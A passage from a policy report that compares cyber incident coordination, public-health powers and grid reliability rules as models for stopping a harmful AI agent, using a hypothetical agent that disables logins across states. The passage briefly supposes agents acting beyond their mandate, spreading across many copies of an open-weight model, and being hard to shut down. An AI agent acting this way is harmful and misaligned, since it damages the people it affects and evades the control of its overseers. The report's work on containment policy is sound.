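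States and localities share warnings through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which a nonprofit runs. For about two decades, federal money let the center offer most services free. CISA cut part of the funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the center that September. The center then began charging for membership. A large state can pay, but a small county may drop out and not hear that the agent disabling its logins has already disabled a neighboring county's.

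### Australia and the European Union

Australia, also a federation, has gone further than the United States. Part 3A of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, added in 2021, lets the national government intervene in a serious cyber incident as a last resort. The home affairs minister must first find that the incident affects a critical infrastructure asset and creates a material risk of serious harm to the country's social or economic stability, defense or national security. The minister must also find that no existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

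The powers then increase in steps. The minister may authorize an order for information. If the minister also finds that the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident itself, the minister may authorize a direction to take a specified action. If a direction would not work, the minister may ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene in the company's systems, but only with the agreement of the prime minister and the defense minister. The minister must normally consult the company first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Authorizations last at most 20 days. Since a 2024 amendment, the government can also use information orders and action directions in serious incidents that are not cyber attacks.

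This law comes closer than anything in American cyber law to covering the login agent. It lets the government direct both an asset's owner and the companies that manage its systems, so the government could plausibly order a firm that runs logins for a major hospital to switch off its agent. It might not be able to direct the developer of the underlying model unless the developer also counted as a manager. Little public evidence exists about how the stronger powers work in practice. Three ministers may not agree within an hour at night. Microsoft told the parliamentary inquiry into the bill that a government could make matters worse by directing a company's response without full knowledge of the company's technology.

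The EU is closer to the American model. Its blueprint for managing cyber crises is a recommendation that the member states' ministers adopted in June 2025. Under the blueprint, national technical teams share data about the attack, and officials responsible for cyber crises meet in a network called EU-CyCLONe. The network builds a shared picture of the incident, assesses the consequences and proposes measures to political leaders. A cyber incident counts as large-scale if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. This gives governments a clear threshold for consulting each other, and it would cover an agent active in two countries. But EU-CyCLONe cannot order a company or a member state to do anything, so each government still has to use its own powers.

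### When one company can stop the harm

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart. The update went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call centers went down. The outage is probably the best precedent for the login agent, because there was no attacker and the harm spread across many countries at once.

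CrowdStrike could see reports from customers around the world, knew what it had just changed and could reverse the change without asking anyone. The update went out just after midnight in Washington. To make any difference, a federal official with the power to order a reversal would have had to learn of the crashes, connect them to CrowdStrike and reach the company in less than 78 minutes, which would have been very hard.

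Millions of machines still crashed in those 78 minutes. If they had crashed at an even pace, every ten minutes cut from the response would have spared more than a million of them. Releasing the update to a small group of customers first would have spared far more. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases of this kind after the incident, and a regulator could have required them beforehand.

Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported 97 percent of its Windows systems back online on July 25 and about 99 percent on July 29. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Containment took little more than an hour but recovery took ten days, and coordination helps much more during recovery. CISA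 could pass on instructions and warn about criminals posing as CrowdStrike support staff without needing the power to command anyone.

Within about ten days in November 2026, Microsoft products, banking systems and the NSA all had outages, and a communications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide. The Director of National Intelligence told Congress that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that every cabinet member with jurisdiction had been involved and that more than 4,000 planes had landed without incident (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

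The FAA could stop flights that week because the law gives it control of the airspace. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Mullin planned to ask companies to share more information about big software updates before releasing them. Companies can presumably decline to do so.

### When thousands of owners have to act

PHP2Shell was the opposite case. On October 21, 2026, the volunteers and companies who maintain PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models. The maintainers could publish the fixes but not install them, because PHP runs on machines belonging to a huge number of website owners and hosting companies. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI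 would find and exploit them before owners could update.

Some owners, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites without waiting, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. The warnings and the quick reaction of large sites may have helped, but attackers may also have found the flaws harder to use than people expected. Five days is also a short time in which to rule out quieter break-ins.

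No single stop order (a binding government order to suspend or shut down a system) could have solved this problem. A government could have ordered its own agencies to update and perhaps pressed the largest hosting companies to do the same, but could not have identified and supervised every site owner in the country within a day. An AI agent running on an open-weight model would be similarly hard to stop because it would have many copies and many operators. In such cases, a clear public warning probably reaches more control points than an order would.

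CISA again relied on a warning on November 30, when it issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). An agentic offensive framework is a set of tools that uses AI agents to carry out stages of a cyberattack for a human attacker. CISA named five, including ARTEX and Cairn, and said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure companies. Because a person chooses the targets, these are ordinary cyberattacks, not control incidents. The frameworks exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organizations at once. Otto notes in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) that Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts.

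Greig reports that Canadian officials described cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. An organization that notices such an attack after two hours has less than an hour to decide what to do. CISA therefore advises organizations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. A hospital could grant this pre-delegated authority to a night-shift technician without any new law.

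The advice is not binding on anyone outside the federal government, and following it takes staff many organizations do not have. Zurier (2026) collected reactions from security executives in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos thought the government was late. He pictured someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. He wanted federal money for shared round-the-clock monitoring and for regional responders who understand industrial equipment. The executives work in the security industry and stand to gain from such spending, but the staffing problem is real. Incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, and some were turning victims away.

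### Whether anyone needs the power to decide

Supporters of coordination first argue that owners know their systems better than the government does. An official in Washington would have to rely on the technician at the water utility to find out which pump a computer controls. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that the federal government should act like a weather station, describing the danger and leaving people to prepare. Owners can also move quickly. Staff at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, and had shut down the whole pipeline by 6:10.

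Knowing one's own system helps less when the cause is somewhere else. CrowdStrike's customers understood their own computers but still could not stop the update. An owner may also have little reason to consider the effects on others. Colonial's shutdown led to fuel shortages across the Southeast, and the company decided when to restart. In response, the federal government used its existing authority over pipeline security to issue binding rules for pipeline companies. American cyber policy is therefore less voluntary than it appears from PPD-41 alone, at least in sectors with a strong regulator.

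A second argument for coordination is that it creates no new coercive power. Companies may tell a helper things they would hide from an agency that could shut them down, and an official who can stop any computer system could misuse that power or make a mistake. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Cairncross made a related argument in October 2026, warning against overregulating AI and urging closer collaboration with industry. Australia's law partly answers these concerns by showing that a government can limit a power of last resort with written conditions, high-level approval and an expiry date. It is hard to judge from outside whether companies share less with a government that has such a power.

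Critics object that under coordination, nobody can decide when the participants disagree. Defenders can reply that the person at the control point always decides, usually quickly. The CrowdStrike and Colonial incidents both support this reply. In the Hugging Face case, too, detection and attribution took far longer than any argument over what to do. On this evidence, a federal power to give orders would have shortened few of the recent large incidents.

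But the companies in those examples wanted to stop the harm. CrowdStrike had no reason to keep crashing its customers' computers, and Colonial feared for its own pipeline. An AI developer may have good commercial reasons to keep an agent running, especially if the harm falls on other people's customers and the evidence is unclear. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew which evaluation was behind the suspicious scanning and let it continue. If the login firm did the same while dispatch systems were failing in ten states, PPD-41 would bring the FBI, CISA and the governors into one group, but the firm could still refuse all of them.

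## Disease outbreaks: local powers with a federal backstop

American health officers can give orders to people who refuse to cooperate, which nobody in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group can do. State laws let them isolate the sick, quarantine people who may have caught a disease, and close businesses that are spreading one. The federal government has a narrower power over diseases that cross state or national borders. Public health is therefore probably the best-developed American example of concurrent power over an emergency.

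### The two American powers

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. A state law let local boards do this whenever they thought it necessary for public health. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused, and a court fined him five dollars. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that judges should not choose between reasonable medical opinions for a health board. Judges could still block an order that was arbitrary or went far beyond what safety required. In November 2020, for example, the Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services.

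The Massachusetts law was an early form of pre-delegated authority. The legislature had already settled who would decide and what they had to find first, so the Cambridge board did not need to ask the governor when smallpox arrived.

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, codified as *Regulations to control communicable diseases*, authorizes federal regulations to stop diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. State and local rules stay in force unless they conflict with an exercise of this federal power. Federal officials may detain people only for diseases on a list that the president sets by executive order. In 2014, President Obama widened the list's entry for severe respiratory illnesses to cover new ones that could cause a pandemic, and officials relied on that wording for COVID-19 in 2020. A law on AI incidents could likewise describe a type of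 harm without naming the systems that might cause it.

*Measures in the event of inadequate local control* (Code of Federal Regulations, 42 CFR 70.2), a federal regulation, turns section 361 into a backstop. If the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) finds that a state's measures "are insufficient to prevent the spread" of a disease to another state, the director may take whatever measures he or she "deems reasonably necessary", such as inspection or disinfection. The regulation does not require the state's consent and sets no expiry date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held this power until a rule in the Federal Register (2000) moved the part concerning people to the CDC. The FDA kept the part concerning animals and products.

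The CDC has little capacity to take over a state's response because it has no police force and, under the anti-commandeering rule, cannot order state health officers to act for it. In January 2020 it quarantined 195 Americans whom the government had flown from Wuhan to a California air base, its first such order in more than fifty years. It never used its backstop power to impose a lockdown on a state, but it used that power to stop landlords from evicting tenants, and lost in the Supreme Court.

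### The eviction case

Congress banned some evictions for 120 days in March 2020 and let the ban lapse that summer. The CDC then imposed a broader ban, reasoning that people who lost their homes would move in with others, sometimes in another state, and take the virus with them. In *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let a ruling against the CDC's ban take effect (SCOTUSblog, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*).

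The justices disagreed about how two sentences of section 361 fit together. The first authorizes regulations that the government judges necessary. The second lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals and articles, followed by "other measures". The majority concluded from the list that Congress had in mind finding, isolating and destroying the disease itself, and reasoned that evictions affected interstate infection much less directly. It added that Congress must speak clearly before an agency can use a power of vast economic importance or intrude on a matter that states normally govern, such as landlord-tenant relations. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the second sentence added powers without limiting the first. He also pointed out that section 361 undisputedly allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people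 more than a ban on evictions does.

The last version of the eviction ban applied only in counties with substantial or high transmission and lapsed when transmission fell. Breyer noted that fewer than 20 percent of counties would have met the test in June 2021, compared with more than 90 percent by late August. This local trigger was well designed, but the majority thought the CDC lacked the power to impose the ban at all.

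The backstop regulation still exists, but the ruling probably confines it to measures aimed directly at infection. A federal agency that used an old, general statute to stop an AI agent would risk the same objection. An order to turn off the login agent would at least resemble isolating the source of a disease, but an order suspending a popular model across the economy would look more like the eviction ban and would need clear authorization from Congress.

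### Germany's numerical trigger

Germany changed who held power over restrictions partway through the pandemic. During the first year, the states (Länder) set most restrictions under the federal Infection Protection Act. Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the state governments met regularly to agree on a common line, but their agreements were not binding. On March 3, 2021, they agreed that districts with high infection rates would return to tighter rules, but several states then delayed or softened the change. Later that month, the leaders agreed on an Easter shutdown after an overnight meeting. Merkel withdrew it the next day as unworkable and apologized. The leaders canceled their next conference, and the federal government turned to parliament.

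The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the "federal emergency brake" on April 21, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *The Summary Proceedings before the Federal Constitutional Court*, and it took effect two days later as section 28b of the Act. It used a figure that Germans already saw daily in the news, the seven-day incidence:

incidence = 100,000 × (new infections in the last seven days ÷ population)

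If the incidence in a city or district exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, the national rules took effect there two days later. A district of 200,000 people whose weekly total of new infections was above 200 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would come under the rules on Friday. The rules allowed a household to meet only one other person and, with exceptions, kept people at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Above 165, schools also had to stop teaching in person. The rules ended two days after the incidence had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days. Because leaving the rules took longer than entering them, a district near the threshold did not switch back and forth every few days.

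The scheme operated automatically once the numbers came in, and no Land government could refuse to follow it. A Land could keep stricter rules but not looser ones. The scheme expired on June 30.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfews and contact limits that November, according to its summary, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021). The federation could legislate because power over communicable diseases is concurrent, and parliament could write rules that applied without further administrative action. The court found the restrictions proportionate partly because they were short and affected only districts above the threshold. Where scientific knowledge was tentative, parliament needed only a tenable assessment of the available evidence. Still, governments may consider extensive curfews only in situations of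 extreme danger, according to the court's full order, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021).

That review came five months after the rules had expired, although in May the court had considered and refused an urgent request to suspend the curfew. The expiry date and the automatic exit did more to protect the people affected. If AI rules use automatic triggers, full judicial review will probably also come too late to help the people affected.

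It is harder to establish whether the brake slowed the virus. Reported infections peaked within days of its start, too soon for the law to be the cause, because infections take about a week to appear in the figures. Many Länder already had similar restrictions, and people were taking precautions voluntarily. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* concludes that official measures and voluntary caution controlled the virus in 2021 only in combination, though it warns against taking its exact figures literally. The brake is good evidence that a federation can make a numerical trigger work legally and administratively, but weaker evidence that this trigger saved lives.

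### Australia and Canada

Australia's national government had a much stronger power than the CDC's but mostly left lockdowns to the states. Under the Biosecurity Act 2015, the governor-general may declare a human biosecurity emergency for up to three months at a time. The health minister may then give almost any direction needed to control the disease, and these directions override other Australian laws. The government declared an emergency on March 18, 2020, and kept it in force until April 2022. It used the power mainly at the national border, for example to stop cruise ships from entering and residents from leaving.

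The prime minister and the heads of the state and territory governments coordinated the rest through a National Cabinet, which they created in March 2020. It could settle a common position in an afternoon because each member had the power to carry out the decision in their own jurisdiction. Despite its name, it could not bind its members, and they also acted independently. Western Australia closed its border to the rest of the country in April 2020, and the High Court upheld the closure that November. A federal inquiry in 2024 praised the National Cabinet's early work but found that cooperation later weakened.

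Canada's response to SARS in 2003 suffered because governments had not settled how to share information. The disease killed 44 people there, all in the Toronto area. A national advisory committee under David Naylor found that Ottawa and Ontario had no working agreement on sharing case data, so federal officials struggled to tell other countries how the outbreak was developing. Ontario's own inquiry, under Justice Archie Campbell, found confusion within the province, which had put two officials jointly in charge of the response. Staff in Toronto tracked some cases on paper because the provincial database could not handle an outbreak.

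Naylor's report led Canada to create a national public health agency in 2004. Yet in 2021 the federal auditor general found that the agency still had not resolved long-standing problems getting data from the provinces. A new lead agency helps little if the bodies that hold the information aren't required to share it.

### Measuring the cost of division

Some of the best evidence on uncoordinated response comes from the first American lockdowns. In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used location data from tens of millions of phones to track movement in 2,502 counties from March 1 to April 18, 2020. They compared changes in movement in counties that issued shelter-in-place orders with changes at the same time in counties that did not. They then added to the comparison the orders in force in other places, weighting each place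 by how often people traveled between it and the county and how many Facebook friendships linked the two.

In the simplest comparison, a county's order reduced the number of places people visited by 6 percent. When the estimate included geographic neighbors, the county's own order accounted for 4 percent and orders in half of the connected places for another 2.3 percent. The effect across state lines was larger. If every other state had an order, people in a given state visited 13 percent fewer places. Orders in about a third of the states most connected to a given state reduced movement there as much as its own order did.

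The researchers used a simple game to estimate what states lose by deciding separately. Each state wants to reduce movement by a target amount T. It chooses how strict a policy p to adopt, each unit of policy costs c, and a share s of the other state's policy spills over. For two states, a simplified version is

loss = (T − p₁ − s·p₂)² + c·p₁

for the first state, and the same with the numbers swapped for the second. If the states are identical and each minimizes its own loss, both fall short of the target by c/2. If they minimize their combined loss, the shortfall is c/(2(1 + s)), because each now counts the benefit of its restrictions to the other. With a spillover of one half, cooperation reduces the shortfall by a third. In the full model, Holtz and colleagues found that failing to coordinate could leave states up to 69 percent worse off.

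That figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of restrictions, and it comes from a game that compares real governors with a planner who knows every state's target and makes no mistakes. The evidence for the measured spillovers is stronger, but it covers movement, not infections or deaths. A follow-up, *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021), estimated that travel from locked-down places to open ones rose by 12 to 29 percent. The first study had found a rise of only 0.55 percent between pairs of counties, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

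Other researchers have estimated the effect of earlier action by fitting a model to the recorded epidemic, then rerunning it with a different date for the restrictions. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that locking England down a week sooner would have reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400). It estimates that waiting another week would have raised them to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by June 1.

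Regressions on American county data give a smaller effect. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* finds that adopting measures one day sooner is associated with 1.9 percent lower mortality. Over seven days, that would compound to about 13 percent, compared with 47 percent in the first English estimate. The places and measures differ, so neither figure refutes the other, but the gap is a reason not to quote a single number.

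None of these models can show how people would have behaved if governments had acted differently. Many people were already staying home before any order, and they might have taken an earlier order less seriously when fewer people were dying. Governments also tend to act because an epidemic is getting worse, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an order from the conditions that prompted it. *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities* acknowledges this problem in its results.

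The English figures are also weak evidence about federalism. The government in London could lock down all of England without asking any regional government, and by these estimates it still acted late. The figures support deciding early, but they give no reason to expect that a central government will do so.

### The case for local variation

In the United States, local officials sometimes moved first against COVID-19. Six counties in the San Francisco Bay Area ordered residents to stay home on March 16, 2020, three days before California issued a statewide order. The federal government never issued one. When only one body may act, everyone has to wait while it corrects a mistake. This delayed testing in February, when the CDC sent state laboratories test kits with a faulty component and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month.

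The right moment to act also varies by region. According to the first English model, locking down a week later might have raised deaths by 117 percent in London but by 248 percent in the North East and Yorkshire, where the epidemic was less advanced, although the regional figures are very uncertain. A single national date will be too late for some regions and needlessly early for others. The German brake partly solved this by applying one national rule to local numbers.

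Supporters of local variation also argue that governments can learn from each other's experiments. From March 2021 the German city of Tübingen let people with a negative rapid test visit shops and cafés. The federal brake ended the trial a few weeks later, before it could produce much clear evidence. Such experiments are also hard to interpret because the spillovers that Holtz and colleagues measured blur the difference between a place that tries a policy and the neighbors it is compared with. Learning from a neighbor's failure helps a state only if it has time to change course. States had weeks to do that during COVID-19, but they would have no time if an AI agent spread in an hour.

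### States coordinating without Washington

In 2025 several states began coordinating on public health because they no longer trusted federal health advice. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June, and the White House fired the agency's director in August. California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance in September, and Hawaii joined almost immediately. A group of northeastern states and New York City formed a similar alliance that month. In October fifteen governors, all Democrats, created the Governors Public Health Alliance to share data and plan for emergencies.

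The western states issued joint vaccine recommendations within about two weeks. Each state could then use its own powers to apply them, for example by changing which vaccines pharmacists may give. The alliances did not need permission from Congress because no member can give another state orders.

An alliance like this could help with the login agent if the affected states had already agreed to share reports and name a contact. The firm would also find ten governors harder to ignore than one. But membership depends more on politics than on where a disease spreads, so the state with the data center might not belong. Its governor could decline to act, just as a state outside the health alliances can ignore their advice.

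### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which 196 countries have joined, require each government to keep a national focal point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread internationally, or it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. WHO can also follow up on press reports and other unofficial sources, and the government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours.

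WHO's director-general, after consulting a committee of experts, may then declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration allows the director-general to recommend measures, but governments may ignore them. WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments did little until March, and an independent panel later described February as a lost month.

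Federations have a further difficulty because a national focal point can report only the cases it knows about. American states send case data to the CDC by agreement and have no general federal duty to do so. When the United States joined the International Health Regulations, it reserved the right to implement them in line with its federal system, leaving states responsible for obligations that fall within their powers.

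Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on September 19, 2025, as WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) announced. They add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The conditions for declaring one include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025).

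The United States rejected the amendments that July. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) wrongly claimed that they would let WHO order global lockdowns. The director-general's recommendations remain non-binding under the amended rules, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms. A few other countries also refused, mostly on grounds of sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy organization of developing countries that considers the refusals misguided. The United States then left WHO on January 22, 2026 (Rubio and Kennedy, *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, 2026). Even a system without command powers may lose an important member that fears it will acquire them, which is a problem for proposals to copy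 the health regulations' notification rules for AI.

### Applying the health model to AI agents

Disease surveillance is the easiest part to copy. Doctors and laboratories report cases under shared definitions, and an epidemiologist can spot a cluster before anyone has identified the germ. If hospitals and counties reported mass login failures to one office in a common format, its staff might notice within minutes that all the victims used the same vendor. That would speed up detection and attribution. As in Canada, it would depend on a duty to report and a working database.

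The CDC's backstop also suggests a usable condition for federal takeover. A federal official could have authority to act after finding that an agent's operator and the state where the agent runs have not done enough to prevent harm in other states. In the login case, the official could make that finding as soon as dispatch systems failed in a second state and the firm refused to stop. After the ruling in the eviction case, Congress would have to list the measures it wants to allow, such as ordering a company to suspend an agent or revoke its credentials.

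Germany's trigger would have to work much faster to contain a fast-moving AI failure. It took at least five days to bring restrictions into force, counting from the first day above the threshold. An epidemic that doubled every three days would roughly triple in that time, but the victims of the agent in the earlier illustration, whose number doubles every ten minutes, would triple in about sixteen minutes. An automatic rule for such an agent would have to count victims continuously and act without waiting for three daily readings, which makes a false alarm more likely. The count would also depend on how carefully the reporting party looked. A district that tested more people found more infections and crossed the German threshold sooner, and a firm that could lose its product for reporting too many failures would have a reason to look less carefully.

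Other health measures rely on features of disease that software lacks. COVID-19 typically took about five days to cause symptoms, which gave health workers time to trace an infected person's contacts and quarantine some of them before they infected others. An AI agent can use a stolen password as soon as it finds it, so responders may have no such interval. Geography also helps much less. Western Australia could keep the virus out for long periods because people carried it and had a limited number of ways to enter the state. A governor cannot close a state border to a program running on a server in another state, and a curfew where the program's victims live would not stop it.

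Health officers restrict millions of healthy people because nobody can switch off a disease. An agent running on many copies of an open-weight model poses a similar problem. Responders have to find each outbreak separately and persuade or order the people at risk to protect themselves.

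## Grid failures: orders and automatic actions agreed in advance

Germany's automatic brake needed at least five days to bring restrictions into force. Automatic devices on a power grid act in about a second, because engineers, companies and regulators have agreed beforehand what the devices will do. If the devices aren't enough, staff in a regional control room can order private companies in several states to cut off their own customers. The companies must normally obey at once and leave any objections until afterwards.

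### Why a grid cannot wait

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so power plants have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The balance shows in the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. Just after a sudden loss of supply, it falls at a rate of

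rate = f₀ × d ÷ (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, d is the power shortage as a share of the generating capacity running, and H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If H is 4 seconds and a 60-hertz grid is suddenly 10 percent short, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second.

The defense against this is load shedding, or cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In 2021 the main Texas grid had relays (automatic switches) set to cut off 5 percent of demand at 59.3 hertz, another 10 percent at 58.9 and another 10 percent at 58.5. In the example, the frequency would reach 59.3 hertz in just under a second. The first cut would halve the shortage, and the next, about a second later, would more than cover the rest. Real frequencies usually fall more slowly because other plants raise their output automatically,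 but there would still be no time to phone anyone. European rules are similar, with cuts that start at 49 hertz and reach about 45 percent of demand by 48 hertz.

Speed matters because other relays, which protect individual generators and lines, can turn a local fault into a cascade. Running too slowly can damage a generator's turbine, so a relay disconnects the generator, which deepens the power shortage. A relay also disconnects an overloaded line, and the line's power shifts instantly to other lines, which may then overload.

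Automatic load shedding can also fail if the shortage is too large. On July 4, 2025, a broken wire disconnected a major Czech power line. Generation then fell unexpectedly, another line overloaded, and part of the country separated from the rest of the grid. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, reports in *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) that this area had too little supply for load shedding to stop the frequency from falling, and it collapsed immediately.

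### Who acts, and in what order

| Layer | Who or what acts | Trigger | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment protection | Relay on a line or generator | Unsafe current, voltage or frequency | Fractions of a second |
| Automatic load shedding | Relays at local substations | A set frequency | About a second |
| Local control room | Grid operator's staff | Overloaded lines or a shortage in their area | Minutes |
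| Regional control room | Reliability coordinator | A threat to the wider region | Minutes |
| Federal government | Energy secretary | A legally defined emergency | Hours or longer |

Local operators have both the power and the duty to act. They must keep their part of the grid reliable and have a plan for cutting off customers by hand quickly enough to help. Reliability coordinators oversee much larger areas. One, the nonprofit MISO, covers all or part of 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba.

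The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, drafts the standards that give coordinators their authority. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) sets out the main one, IRO-001, in full. It requires a coordinator to protect its area by acting directly or issuing instructions. Grid operators, power plants and local distribution companies must comply unless they physically cannot or unless compliance would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. They cannot refuse because they would lose money or because they doubt the danger is real. A company that cannot comply must tell the coordinator.

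The instructions are binding at all times. Federal regulators had pressed for this because an instruction can matter before anyone has declared an emergency. Another standard, NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*, covers cases where two coordinators disagree about whether an emergency exists. The coordinator that identified the emergency writes a plan, and the other affected coordinators must carry it out, again with exceptions for safety and law. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group has no comparable rule for breaking a deadlock.

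Government orders are slower. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or transmit electricity during a war or another emergency, such as a sudden shortage. On February 14, 2021, the Texas grid operator asked for an order letting power plants exceed pollution limits, and the Energy Department issued it that evening. Even a response that quick would be far too slow for a cascade.

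The section lets the secretary decide what counts as an emergency, which invites disputes. In May 2025 the department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open eight days before its planned closure, although MISO had not asked for the order. It then renewed the order more than once, over objections from the state's attorney general.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, has a narrower trigger. The president must first find in writing that a grid security emergency exists or is imminent, for example because of a cyberattack, a solar storm or a physical attack. The energy secretary may then issue orders to grid companies without notice or a hearing. Each order lasts at most 15 days unless the president acts again. If an AI agent disrupted grid software without being instructed to, the disruption might not qualify as an emergency, because the cyber part of the definition requires a malicious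 act.

### August 14, 2003: operators who could not see

The largest blackout in North American history began in northern Ohio, in an area run by the utility FirstEnergy.

| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generator at FirstEnergy's Eastlake power plant shuts down. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails, and its operators do not notice. |
| 14:32 | A neighboring utility, AEP, calls about a shared line that has briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy sees nothing wrong. |
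| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects. |
| 15:32 | A second major line does the same. |
| 15:41 | The line that AEP called about disconnects for good. |
| 15:42 | An operator tells FirstEnergy's IT staff that nothing on the computers seems to be updating. |
| 15:46 | A nuclear plant calls for the third time and warns that it is close to shutting down. |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio. |
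| About 16:13 | The cascade ends. |

About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

Grid policy required operators to have the system ready for another failure within 30 minutes of losing a line. FirstEnergy missed that deadline because it did not know the line was out. Investigators for the two governments concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the wider blackout. That was about 22 percent of the area's demand, but 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts lost in the blackout.

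FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to make that cut but never declared an emergency. They trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, over repeated calls from neighboring grid operators and power plants, and they shared little of what callers told them with one another. Even with better information, they might have struggled to make the cut, because the company had few remotely operated switches and the necessary cut grew with every lost line.

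Authority was a lesser problem at the regional level. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, but the utility had not signed the agreement that would have made MISO's authority clear. The investigators thought MISO should have issued orders anyway, but it did not recognize the danger in time, partly because its monitoring system lacked live data on an important line. AEP's coordinator, PJM, could see that lines near the boundary were overloading, but the two coordinators had no joint procedure for handling such overloads. Trees and faulty software started the trouble, but missing information was the main reason nobody contained it.

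### Why the rules became mandatory

The utilities had created NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout in the Northeast, and until 2005 it relied on peer pressure and mutual interest. NERC found seven violations of its policies when it reviewed the 2003 blackout, but it could not fine anyone for them. Some of the policies were so vague that companies could interpret them to allow poor practice. The investigators made 46 recommendations, and the one they considered most important was that Congress should make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

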